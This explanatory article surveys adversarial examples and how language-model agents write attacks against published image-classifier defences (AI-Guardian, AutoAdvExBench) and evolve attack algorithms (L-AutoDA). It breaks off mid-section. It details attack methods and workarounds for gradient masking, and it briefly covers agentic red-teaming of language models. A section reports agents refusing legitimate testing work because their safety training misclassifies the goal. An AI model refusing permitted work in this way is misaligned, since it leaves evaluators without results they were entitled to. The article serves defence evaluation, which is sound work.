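# Large multimodal models as tools for generating and detecting adversarial examples

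## Adversarial examples and the jobs a multimodal model can do

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still judge it correctly. In the best-known cases, an attacker adds a faint, computed pattern to a photograph, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly assigns it to another class, although the two versions look the same to a person. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to work on spam filters in 2004 and a theoretical precursor in 1988. They credit two groups with independently discovering, in 2013, how to use gradients to produce such inputs against neural networks.

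Researchers have since started using large pretrained models, most of which can handle both images and text, for both attack and defence. They use them to write attack code, search for new attack algorithms, design deceptive images and flag manipulated ones. The models' measured performance on these tasks depends heavily on the evaluation method. The field learned how to evaluate attacks and defences over years in which defences that had seemed sound were later broken.

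### The perturbation budget

Let f be the target model, the classifier that the attacker wants to fool, and let x be an image with correct label y and pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong label, which is harder. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, because its classes can be so similar that mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may mean little.

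Researchers cap pixel changes with a budget because nobody has a formula for the requirement that matters, that a person would still judge the image correctly. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that this budget is a poor match for real threats. The paper defends it because it makes robustness a well-defined quantity, and because a model that fails under a small pixel budget will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. However, robustness within the budget does not imply robustness under realistic conditions.

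Some attacks ignore the budget altogether. An adversarial patch is a visible image region, often printable, that makes a model err when it appears in a scene. Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Lag, RAG*, write the patched image as

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M,

where P is the patch, M is a mask equal to 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Inside the mask the attacker may use any colours at all. Printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and stickers that defeat a road-sign classifier are early physical examples. An unrestricted adversarial image goes further, since the attacker may generate an entirely new picture. With no pixel limit to vouch for it, somebody or something then has to check that a person would still recognise what the picture shows.

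### Why tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that needs nothing more complicated than a linear score. Suppose a classifier computes s = w · x, multiplying each pixel value by a weight and adding up the results. A change δ moves the score by w · δ. Under a budget ε, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the score then rises by

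ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) = ε · m · n,

where m is the mean absolute weight and n the number of pixel values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is 0.0314 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. The average pixel value contributes only 0.0003 of that. If the decision boundary lies less than 0.96 away, the label flips.

Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its contributions cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01 and the direction of each change is random, the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than the adversarial shift. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on random noise also did little to protect a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples after ordinary training, 86% to 90% after training on random noise, and 17.9% after training on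 adversarial examples.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers build them from nearly linear pieces because those are easier to train. Researchers dispute whether the linear argument applies to them. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) collects objections, including that the argument may not hold for large perturbations. It also lists rival explanations that blame gaps in the training data or a reliance on fine high-frequency detail that people barely perceive. The paper treats the cause as an open question and notes that the attack derived from the linear view works regardless.

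That attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It swaps the weights of the linear score for the gradient of the network's loss L, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y)).

For each pixel value, the gradient ∇ₓ L gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and takes one step of size ε. Since the loss of a deep network curves, one big step can overshoot or head the wrong way, and projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small ones:

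xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) ).

Here α is the step size, and Π clips every pixel to within ε of the original image. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

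### What the attacker knows

Computing those gradients exactly requires the model's weights. In the white-box setting, the attacker has these weights and full knowledge of the architecture and training. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals but may be able to send it images and read the labels or confidence scores it returns. With enough queries, the attacker can estimate a useful direction in which to change an image. The attacker can also compute an adversarial example on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target. It often does, since different classifiers tend to misclassify the same adversarial examples.

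Papers define "black-box" and "gray-box" attacks differently. Vassilev and colleagues count query attacks as black-box and use "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge of the model, such as its architecture but not its weights. Zhang and colleagues count query attacks as gray-box and use "black-box" only for transfer attacks. Success rates reported under the same label may therefore not be comparable.

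### Robust accuracy, and how defences inflate it

Defences are usually measured by robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after an attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists results for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes. At a budget of 8/255, a classifier with ordinary training scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The method of Mądry and colleagues reaches 44.04% robust accuracy, and the top entry reaches 73.71%, with 93.68% on clean images.

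Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used, since a weak attack leaves it high and a better one can only lower it. One entry on the leaderboard, a defence called k-winners-take-all, keeps the k largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. A slight change to the input changes which outputs are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient no longer points in a useful direction. The defence had 18.50% robust accuracy under the leaderboard's standard attack suite. Further runs, most of them with an attack that needs no gradients, reduced that to 7.40%.

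Researchers call this property gradient masking. Weak attacks fail because the defence hides useful gradients, which makes it look more robust than it is. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. If a defence passes the image through a step with no usable gradient, their attack runs that step normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If a defence is random, the attack averages the gradient over many random draws.

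They also warned that something is wrong with an evaluation if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, or if an unlimited budget fails to bring accuracy to zero. Other researchers turned these warning signs into a pass-or-fail test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) reject that use in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* because the signs do not cover every case of masking.

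A stricter test is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the particular defence or detector it must beat. Even with this test, researchers can overestimate their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, nearly all of which their inventors had already evaluated with adaptive attacks. They used only known techniques, but each attack took effort because they had to read the paper and its code, guess which component was weak and write a suitable loss function. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". That claim can now be tested using language models that can read a paper, edit its code and run experiments.

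Most defences take one of three approaches, according to Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for agents that attack published defences:

- Robust training teaches the model to classify adversarial examples correctly. In the version of Mądry and colleagues, PGD looks for the worst perturbation of each training image, and the model then learns from the perturbed image with its correct label.
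- Detection with rejection leaves the target model alone and adds a separate test that refuses suspicious inputs.
- Purification cleans the image before classification, for instance with a denoiser, in the hope of removing the perturbation.

A multimodal model fits most easily into detection, because the operator can place it beside an existing classifier without retraining anything.

### Two kinds of multimodal model

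An image-text model maps images and texts into one vector space and scores how well they match. CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced, is the standard example. It has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector u and one that turns a text into a vector v. The score is the cosine similarity

S = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between the vectors. Training uses batches of N matching pairs. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes it, CLIP computes all N × N similarities, and the training raises those of the true pairs and lowers the rest. *Transductive Zero-Shot and Few-Shot CLIP* (2024) puts the training set at 400 million pairs.

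The result is a classifier that needs no training on the task. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose text vector is most similar to the image vector. To get probabilities, CLIP divides the similarities by a small constant, the temperature, and passes them through a softmax, which exponentiates them and scales the results to sum to 1. This magnifies small gaps, so at a temperature of 0.01, a similarity lead of 0.05 becomes odds of e⁵, or roughly 148 to 1. Some detectors, such as Multi-Shield, work directly from these scores.

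A generative multimodal model, such as GPT-4o or LLaVA, takes images and text and answers in text. A user can ask it any question, including whether a picture contains an adversarial patch, and can include examples of known patches in the question. However, a bare "yes" or "no" gives an operator no threshold to adjust, unlike the numerical score an image-text model returns.

Papers do not always distinguish between the two kinds of model. Kazoom and colleagues use "vision-language model" for both, and some papers use "multimodal large language model" for both. A claim that such a model "detects attacks" can therefore refer to either a similarity score or a written verdict, which require different amounts of compute and have different weaknesses.

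### The jobs

| Job | What goes in | What comes out | Skill it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attack code | A defence's paper and source code | A program that produces adversarial images | Code only |
| Searching for algorithms | Existing attack programs and their measured results | New candidate attack programs | Code only |
| Designing images | A description or source picture, and the error the attacker wants | An image or patch, or a text prompt for an image generator | Vision, or language that steers an image generator |
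| Judging results | A candidate image and a question about it | A verdict on what a person would see in it | Vision |
| Detecting attacks | An incoming image, sometimes with the target model's label or known examples | A score, or a yes-or-no answer | Vision |

The two coding jobs do not depend on the model's ability to process images. The defences in the benchmark by Carlini and colleagues all protect image classifiers, but the agent's task is to read text and write software, which a text-only language model could attempt. A good result on the benchmark is evidence of programming skill, but not of the ability to notice a perturbed photograph. Judging and detecting do depend on vision, but the judge or detector is also a neural network, and adversarial images exist for it too.

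### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each input a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more clean inputs, so a detection rate means little without the false-positive rate.

ROC-AUC summarizes a detector's performance over all possible thresholds in one number. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen adversarial input above a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. For example, if three clean images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three adversarial ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the adversarial image scores higher in eight of the nine possible clean-adversarial pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 89%. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector catches two of the three attacks but wrongly flags one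 of the three clean images, a false-positive rate that would make it useless in most deployments.

A high ROC-AUC therefore does not guarantee that a workable threshold exists, and someone still has to choose one. Kazoom and colleagues, whose system compares image regions with stored patches, chose a cosine similarity of 0.77 as the best trade-off. Like robust accuracy, ROC-AUC holds only for the attacks in the test set. If those attacks targeted only the classifier, the ROC-AUC does not measure how well the detector would perform against an adaptive attack.

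## Agents that write attack code against published defences

An adaptive attack requires a plan for getting around the defence and a program that carries it out. Tramèr and colleagues thought nobody could automate such attacks. At first, language models wrote the programs while a human expert still did the planning.

### GPT-4 and the AI-Guardian defence

AI-Guardian appeared in 2023 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, had GPT-4 write the code for an attack on it. The defence depends on three secrets: a mask M, a pattern Z and a permutation P that shuffles the class labels. The mask equals 1 for pixels that stay and 0 for pixels that the pattern covers, which gives the transformation

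t(x) = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ Z.

During training, the network f learns to give the ordinary answer on an ordinary image, f(x) = y, and the shuffled answer on an image that carries the pattern, f(t(x)) = P(y). To classify an image, the defended system pastes in the pattern, runs the network and undoes the shuffle:

g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

The attacker knows the weights of f and can send images to g and read its scores, but does not know M, Z or P. In theory, an adversarial example computed on f alone should then fail against g. Carlini's attack extracts the secrets one at a time:

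1. To find the mask, the attacker sends g an all-black image and then a series of images with a single lit pixel. If lighting a pixel leaves the scores unchanged, the pattern must cover it. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this takes 785 queries.
2. To find the permutation, the attacker needs only f. Because f has learned to answer P(y) for images of class y that carry the pattern, a small change that pushes class y towards P(y) is easier to find than one that pushes it towards any other class. The attack spends ten optimisation steps on every pair of classes and picks the easiest target for each.
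3. To find the pattern, the attacker builds a copy of g with a guessed pattern and adjusts the guess by gradient descent until the copy gives the same scores as the original. Each query returns ten scores, so about 78 queries would be enough, and the attacker can reuse the answers from the search for the mask.

Carlini trained 100 models with different secrets, and the attack recovered every secret perfectly. An attacker who has the secrets can run an ordinary gradient attack on the complete defence. On the official models, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, this attack produced its chosen wrong label 92% of the time and reduced accuracy to 0%. AI-Guardian's inventors had claimed 98% robustness. Carlini puts it at 8% after the attack, apparently the share of targeted attempts that failed. The inventors acknowledged that the attack works.

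GPT-4 made none of the strategic decisions. Carlini picked this defence partly because its published evaluation looked wrong. In that evaluation, attacks succeeded less than 30% of the time even at a budget of 2.0, which is twice the full pixel range and lets an attacker replace any image with any other. He also supplied every idea for the attack, including bad ones. At one point he asked GPT-4 to recover the pattern before realising that he needed the permutation first, so the attack failed even though the code ran correctly.

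GPT-4 almost never made mistakes in routine code such as a training loop. It made errors in the complicated algorithmic parts and repeated them after Carlini had corrected them. When an instruction was unclear, it wrote a program that did something else instead of asking for clarification. Carlini says he wrote none of the attack code, although he fixed simple bugs by hand where that was quicker. GPT-4 produced code for each prompt in under a minute, but he had no doubt that he could have written the whole attack faster himself. He tested only one defence, which he had chosen because it looked weak.

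### How AutoAdvExBench selects its defences

AutoAdvExBench requires an agent (a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a code interpreter) to plan and write the attack without a human expert. Carlini and colleagues released a preprint in March 2025 and presented a revised version at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) that summer. The preprint contains the step-by-step results, and the conference version adds newer models and reports higher scores.

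The team began with 612,495 papers, nearly everything posted to a large preprint server in ten years. A simple text classifier reduced these to just over 10,000 papers on adversarial machine learning, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe a defence. The team discarded papers without public code and hand-picked 211 that clearly differed from each other. For example, dozens of papers vary the details of adversarial training, and an attack on one would probably work on the rest, so the team kept only a few.

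Then they tried to run the code. Most of it still did not work after a few hours of effort, usually because it needed outdated libraries or lacked instructions. They got the code running for 46 papers published between 2015 and 2024. These papers gave 51 implementations, because some propose several defences and some defences exist in more than one version.

The benchmark therefore tests agents only on the roughly one in five defences that experts could get running. Anyone who wants to test an arbitrary published defence has to get it running first, and the benchmark does not measure whether an agent could do that.

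Another 24 defences come from a self-study course that Carlini and Kurakin wrote at Google in 2020. These are also from the research literature, but rewritten to be as short and clear as possible for students. Carlini and colleagues compare them to capture-the-flag exercises, the puzzles that security professionals train on.

### When a defence counts as broken

The agent may receive the defence's paper and source code, a correct program for running the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It must return an altered version of each image within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. The benchmark allows any method of altering the images and does not limit computing time, cost or failed attempts. It measures only how many of the altered images the defence still classifies correctly.

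A defence counts as broken if its robust accuracy falls below half of its clean accuracy. For example, a defence that classifies 90% of clean images correctly is broken if its robust accuracy falls below 45%. An agent that returned every image unchanged would leave the average accuracy at 85.8%.

Some attacks lowered accuracy far more than the threshold for a break requires. An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced the accuracy of k-winners-take-all, the gradient-masking defence from the RobustBench leaderboard, from 85.0% to 2.0%. All six agent set-ups in the preprint's detailed results reduced the accuracy of BAARD, a defence that rejects suspicious inputs, from 94.1% to below 2%.

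The threshold is a problem when defences are somewhat robust. The best agent reduced TRADES, a form of robust training, from a clean accuracy of 85.4% to 57.2%. The benchmark counts this as a failed attack, but readers cannot tell from the number alone whether the attack was weak or the defence is robust. The top entry on RobustBench keeps well over half of its clean accuracy under attack, so it would stay "unbroken" even against that leaderboard's own attacks. A perfect agent might therefore score well below 100%. Carlini and colleagues also recommend reporting the average robust accuracy, which has no such cut-off.

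They also warn against reading too much into a successful attack. They may have simplified some defences or chosen poor settings in order to run so many, so breaking a defence in the benchmark does not conclusively refute the original method.

### The four steps of an attack

Even with eight attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and o1 produced no successful attacks when simply given each defence's paper and source code and asked to break it. When the models received error messages and could rewrite their code up to 30 times, they broke three defences between them. General-purpose coding agents did not do significantly better.

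Carlini and colleagues then built an agent for this task. It can read and write files, run any code and check whether it has completed a step. It works through the same four steps as a human attacker:

1. Write a forward pass, a function that takes an image as a tensor (the kind of numerical array that deep-learning libraries use) and returns the defence's class probabilities.
2. Make that function differentiable, so that the library can compute a gradient from the output back to the pixels.
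3. Run FGSM, the single-step attack, to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. Extend it to PGD, the attack with many small steps, and return the resulting images.

The agent thus adapts known attacks to a particular defence, whereas a system such as L-AutoDA searches for new attack algorithms. The preprint counts how many of the 51 real defences each agent got through at each step:

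| Model | Forward pass | Differentiable | FGSM | PGD | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 72.7% |
| o1 | 18 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 76.6% |
| o3-mini | 14 | 12 | 5 | 3 | 78.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 67.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 63.5% |

The final count follows from measured accuracy. The intermediate ones are softer, because somebody has to judge whether a gradient is "useful", for instance.

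Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defences, and 20 of those failures came at the first step, before it had attacked anything. Many defences alter the image in plain Python, and the agent often could not rewrite these alterations as tensor operations. Randomised defences were also a problem because their outputs vary slightly on every run. The outputs of the agent's version therefore did not exactly match those of the original, and the agent sometimes did not recognise that its solution was correct.

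Another nine defences dropped out at the second step, almost always because they contained a component without a usable gradient. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classification:

q(x) = round(10x) / 10.

The function q rounds both 0.43 and 0.431 to 0.4. Since a tiny change in x usually leaves q(x) unchanged, the slope of q is zero almost everywhere. The chain rule multiplies the network's gradient by that slope, so the gradient at the pixels is also zero. FGSM then adds ε · sign(0) = 0 and returns the original image. A human attacker would round as usual in the forward pass but treat the slope of q as 1 when computing the gradient, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

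For rounding, the substitute is easy to guess. It takes more thought for the benchmark's defences that use JPEG compression or nearest-neighbour search.

The agent failed at the FGSM step on nine more defences, where its gradient was not zero but was useless for finding adversarial examples. For one defence, the agent wrapped the troublesome operation in a block and wrote its own gradient for it, which returned the sum of the input pixels. The code runs without an error, but the numbers it produces have nothing to do with how the defence classifies the image.

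The last two failed at PGD because of gradient masking. The agent could keep stepping along the gradient without getting closer to a misclassification, and it never found the right fix. A human evaluator would treat this as a warning sign and either switch to an attack that needs no gradients or look for the component that hides them.

Old code was a separate obstacle. Sixteen of the 51 implementations use version 1 of TensorFlow, an old release of Google's machine-learning library, and no model broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that do not exist in that version and spent most of their time on the resulting errors. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rises from 22% (11 of 51) to 31% (11 of 35).

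Much of the low score therefore reflects difficulty with ordinary software engineering. A model that was better at translating old code would break more defences, even if it knew nothing more about adversarial examples. Better translation would not help with the failures at the later steps, where the agent had running code but misread what the code was doing.

### Teaching code and real code

The ICML version leads with the combined results of an ensemble of agents. Carlini and colleagues report that the ensemble broke 87% of the teaching defences and 37% of the real ones.

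| Agent | Teaching defences broken | Real defences broken | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% | Both |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% | Preprint |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% | ICML |
| Ensemble | 87% | 37% | ICML |

The preprint reports Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate on real defences inconsistently. Its step-by-step count shows six successes out of 51, or 12%, but the text gives 13%. A figure caption gives nine successes, or 17%. The results for individual defences support the count of six, and the ICML version keeps 13%.

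Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 teaching defences and Opus 4 broke 19, but Opus 4 succeeded more than twice as often on real code. An evaluator who used only the teaching defences would have judged the two models about equal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than 3.5 Sonnet on the teaching defences but better on real code. Small gaps mean little with so few defences, since the standard error of a 30% score on 51 defences is about six percentage points.

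Pooling agents is a fair way to test a defence, because a defence is only as strong as the best attack against it. It also helps because the agents do not all break the same easy targets. In the preprint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reduced Sabre, a defence from 2024, from 99.8% to 3.1%. The same model with extended reasoning left Sabre at 98.9%, but broke a defence called guided complement entropy that no other agent broke. The agents together broke 14 of the 51 real defences.

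Extended reasoning generally did not help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better without it than with it, and also outperformed the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. Carlini and colleagues also had o3-mini advise Claude 3.5 Sonnet after every five actions, and the success rate fell. They point to earlier work in which reasoning models needed a substantially different agent design, so these scores may partly reflect a poor fit between model and agent.

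### What an automated evaluation costs, and what a failure means

Model fees ranged from $0.51 per defence for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $3.74 for o1, and running the whole benchmark took 24 to 56 hours on a single-GPU machine. Attacking all 51 real defences therefore costs about $26 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which broke six, and $191 with o1, which broke three. That is roughly $4 and $64 per success. Carlini's AI-Guardian paper estimates that a human expert typically needs a few hours to break a published defence. An agent costs much less than that much expert time, so it makes sense to try one before paying for an expert.

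An agent's success is easy to verify, because anyone can run the defence on the altered images. A failure is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 80% of published defences are breakable and that the ensemble breaks 37% of all defences. About two-thirds of the survivors (43 out of 63) would still be breakable, so withstanding the ensemble would raise the chance that a defence is sound only from 20% to about 32%.

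Other software is meant to automate the diagnosis that the agents missed. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes an open-source framework that screens a defence for gradient masking before running slower attacks from a library of more than 50. Talluri reports that the screen was right in 92% of the cases it flagged on models from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That figure does not count the masked defences that the screen missed, which are the ones that would mislead an evaluator. Popovic and colleagues had objected on similar grounds to using warning signs as a pass-or-fail test.

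An agent can also use such a library. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a system in which the operator states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attacks, combines them with transformations of the input, runs them and writes a report. The system covers attacks on both image classifiers and language models. The case study reports a success rate of about 85% against a language model, Meta's Llama Scout, so it does not show how well the agent would do against a defended classifier.

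### Agents that refuse to attack

Dheekonda said in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* that the agent sometimes refuses legitimate testing work because the underlying model classifies the operator's goal as harmful. This happens with models that have strong safety training and with sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons. For that reason, the Llama Scout study used Kimi 2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both to carry out the attacks and to judge the results.

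These refusals arose in tests of language models, where the attack itself has to include a dangerous request. Changing pixels so that a classifier mistakes a cat for a dog involves no such request, and GPT-4 wrote Carlini's attack code when asked. Refusals may therefore be rarer in work on image defences, but Dheekonda gave no rate for either kind of test. Evaluators should record refusals separately. A refusal means that no attack was run, so counting it as a failed attack makes the defence look more robust than it is.

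### Did the models already know the answers?

Published attacks already break some of the defences in AutoAdvExBench. A model trained on much of the internet may have seen the attack paper or even the code. It would then be reproducing a known solution instead of finding one, a problem researchers call benchmark contamination.

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons not to worry much about contamination, the possibility that the models saw the published attacks during training. Success rates were low, so any contamination had not made the models good at the task. Putting the published attack paper directly into the model's context also did not significantly improve the success rate, so a vague memory of the attack should not help much either.

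The first reason has weakened since the preprint, because the best result on real defences has risen from 21% to 37%. The second still partly holds, but it applies to the models that the team tested. A stronger agent might use what it reads or remembers. Remembered attack code could be more useful than a paper, since the agents mostly fail at programming. The cleanest test would use defences that appeared after a model's training data ends, and Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with new defences as researchers publish them.

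Giving the agents the defence's paper did not help either, and sometimes made results worse. Carlini and colleagues explain that the agents got stuck on the code before a description of the method could help. They add that human attackers also learn more from a defence's code than from the imperfect description in its paper.

### Newer models

The newest model with a published AutoAdvExBench score appears to be Claude Opus 4, released in 2025. The public record of agent runs, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, includes only GPT-4o, o1 and variants of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Talluri's 2026 paper still repeats the preprint's 75% and 13% and ranks the gap between exercises and real code second among five open problems. All these results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, so they don't establish a limit on what current agents can do.

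*Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) is the nearest test of a 2026 model, but it is easier in an important respect. It gave agents a medical prediction model, patient data and a written specification. Within 40 turns, an agent had to program four security tests, including FGSM and an attack that moves step by step towards the model's decision boundary, and combine the results into a single score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and GPT-4o completed 11. GPT-4o's failures included sessions that ended before it had saved a report, an arithmetic error and an empty file.

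Eniolade's agents worked from pseudocode on models that predict outcomes from tables of patient data, and they did not have to diagnose a failing attack. The perfect scores show that newer models can reliably program a standard attack from a description, which is roughly the third step in AutoAdvExBench once the gradient works, but not whether they would notice gradient masking in somebody else's code. There is some evidence that agents can now do more than follow instructions. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised new attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing ones against language models, and it proposes this kind of automated research as the minimum standard for evaluating a defence.

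## Language models that search for new attack algorithms

The agents that Carlini and colleagues tested mostly adapted existing attacks. Inventing an attack means writing a new rule for choosing the next image to try. A language model can propose such rules as short programs, and a computer can test each one by running it.

Evolutionary search keeps a set of candidates, varies the better ones and drops the rest. It has long been used in this field, but usually on the images themselves. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the One Pixel Attack, which evolves the positions and colours of a few altered pixels. That search has to start again for every picture, whereas a good attack program, once found, can be run on any picture.

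### Attacks that see only the label

L-AutoDA, the main example of such a search, looks for decision-based attacks, which are black-box attacks on a model that returns only its predicted label, without confidence scores. A small change to a correctly classified image usually leaves the label unchanged, so the attacker can't tell which direction to try next.

A decision-based attack therefore starts on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The attacker takes any image that the model assigns to another class and moves it towards the original, keeping the wrong label all the way. The aim is to

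minimise ‖x − x₀‖₂ subject to C(x) ≠ C(x₀),

where x₀ is the original image and C(x) is the label the model returns for x. The distance ‖x − x₀‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. It limits the total change, whereas the budget ε limits each pixel value separately. For a CIFAR-10 image, a distance of 0.5 spread evenly over all 3,072 values would change each by about 2.3/255.

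Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the model answers "dog" if their values add up to more than 1 and "cat" otherwise. The original is (0.2, 0.2), a cat, and the attack starts from (0.9, 0.3), a dog at a distance of 0.707. One step goes like this:

1. Move a tenth of the way towards the original, to (0.83, 0.29).
2. Add a little random noise, say (−0.03, +0.06), which gives (0.80, 0.35).
3. Ask the model for the label. The values add up to 1.15, so the answer is "dog". The distance has fallen to 0.618, and the attack keeps the new point.

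With noise of (−0.08, −0.09), the result would have been (0.75, 0.20). That is even closer to the original, but the model classifies it as a cat, so the attack would have discarded it and tried again from (0.9, 0.3). The attack adds noise because a straight line towards the original meets the boundary at a distance of 0.530 from it, while the nearest point on the boundary, (0.5, 0.5), is only 0.424 away. Random sideways moves let the attack move along the boundary towards that point.

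The Boundary Attack (2018) is a random walk of this kind. Each failed guess uses a query, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) describes the method as very inefficient because it searches blindly. Later attacks use some queries to find a direction. HopSkipJump (2020) tests many random changes around a point on the boundary and uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces.

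### L-AutoDA's loop

Automated search for such attacks predates the use of language models. In *AutoDA*, Fu, Dong and colleagues (2022) built a search space of possible attack algorithms and an efficient way to explore it. This required a small, purpose-built programming language with its own code generator and testing system. In *L-AutoDA*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) replaced these components with GPT-3.5, which writes ordinary Python.

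GPT-3.5 wrote only the function that proposes a new point from the original image x₀, the current adversarial image x, random noise r and a step size s. Guo and colleagues fixed the outer program, which follows the steps in the example: it calls this function, queries the model under attack, and keeps the new point if the label is still wrong and the distance to x₀ has shrunk.

The outer program also adjusts s, enlarging it when more than a quarter of recent steps succeed and shrinking it when fewer do. After a long run of failures, s falls by about 7% per query. Guo and colleagues took this rule from AutoDA.

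The search itself runs as follows:

1. A prompt describes the four inputs, lists permitted operations such as addition and the dot product, and asks for a novel algorithm. GPT-3.5 writes the initial programs from this prompt alone, without any existing attack to copy.
2. The scoring program runs each candidate on the first eight images of the CIFAR-10 test set, with 8,000 queries per image. The score is the mean distance that remains at the end, so lower is better.
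3. The search keeps the programs with the best scores.
4. GPT-3.5 receives pairs of programs and combines them into new ones (crossover). Half the time, it also makes a small change to a program (mutation).
5. The new programs go back to step 2. Guo and colleagues ran 20 generations of 10 candidates each.

*Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) describes a general version of this loop, in which each candidate has a plain-language description as well as code, and the language model revises both.

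An error in the prompt does not necessarily ruin the search. The prompt told GPT-3.5 that the step size ranges from 0.5 to 1.5, but in the experiments it starts at 0.001. A program that relied on this range would move most of the way to the original in one step and get a bad score.

### The winning program

With d = x₀ − x for the direction towards the original, the best program of the last generation proposes

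x′ = x + s · (d + d/N) + s · (r + s · r/N),

where N is the length of d or of r, whichever is greater. Guo and colleagues credit the extra term d/N with making the search efficient. That is hard to square with the arithmetic. The noise r consists of 3,072 standard normal values, so its length is about 55, and d cannot be longer than that when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. N is therefore always about 55. The term d/N adds less than 2% to d, and at a step size of 0.001 the last term adds about 0.002% to r. What remains is

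x′ ≈ x + s · (d + r).

The program moves a small fraction of the way to the original and adds noise in proportion, as in the two-pixel example. Guo and colleagues write that the initial programs did not depend on human design principles. However, people wrote the outer program, which already combines elements of the Boundary Attack and other random walks. GPT-3.5 may well have seen descriptions of those attacks during training, too. The search seems to have found a simple and well-balanced version of a known idea.

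### Do the gains hold outside the search?

Guo and colleagues tested the winner on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 100 from each class. The target model was a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. They counted an attack on an image as successful if the final distance was below 0.5.

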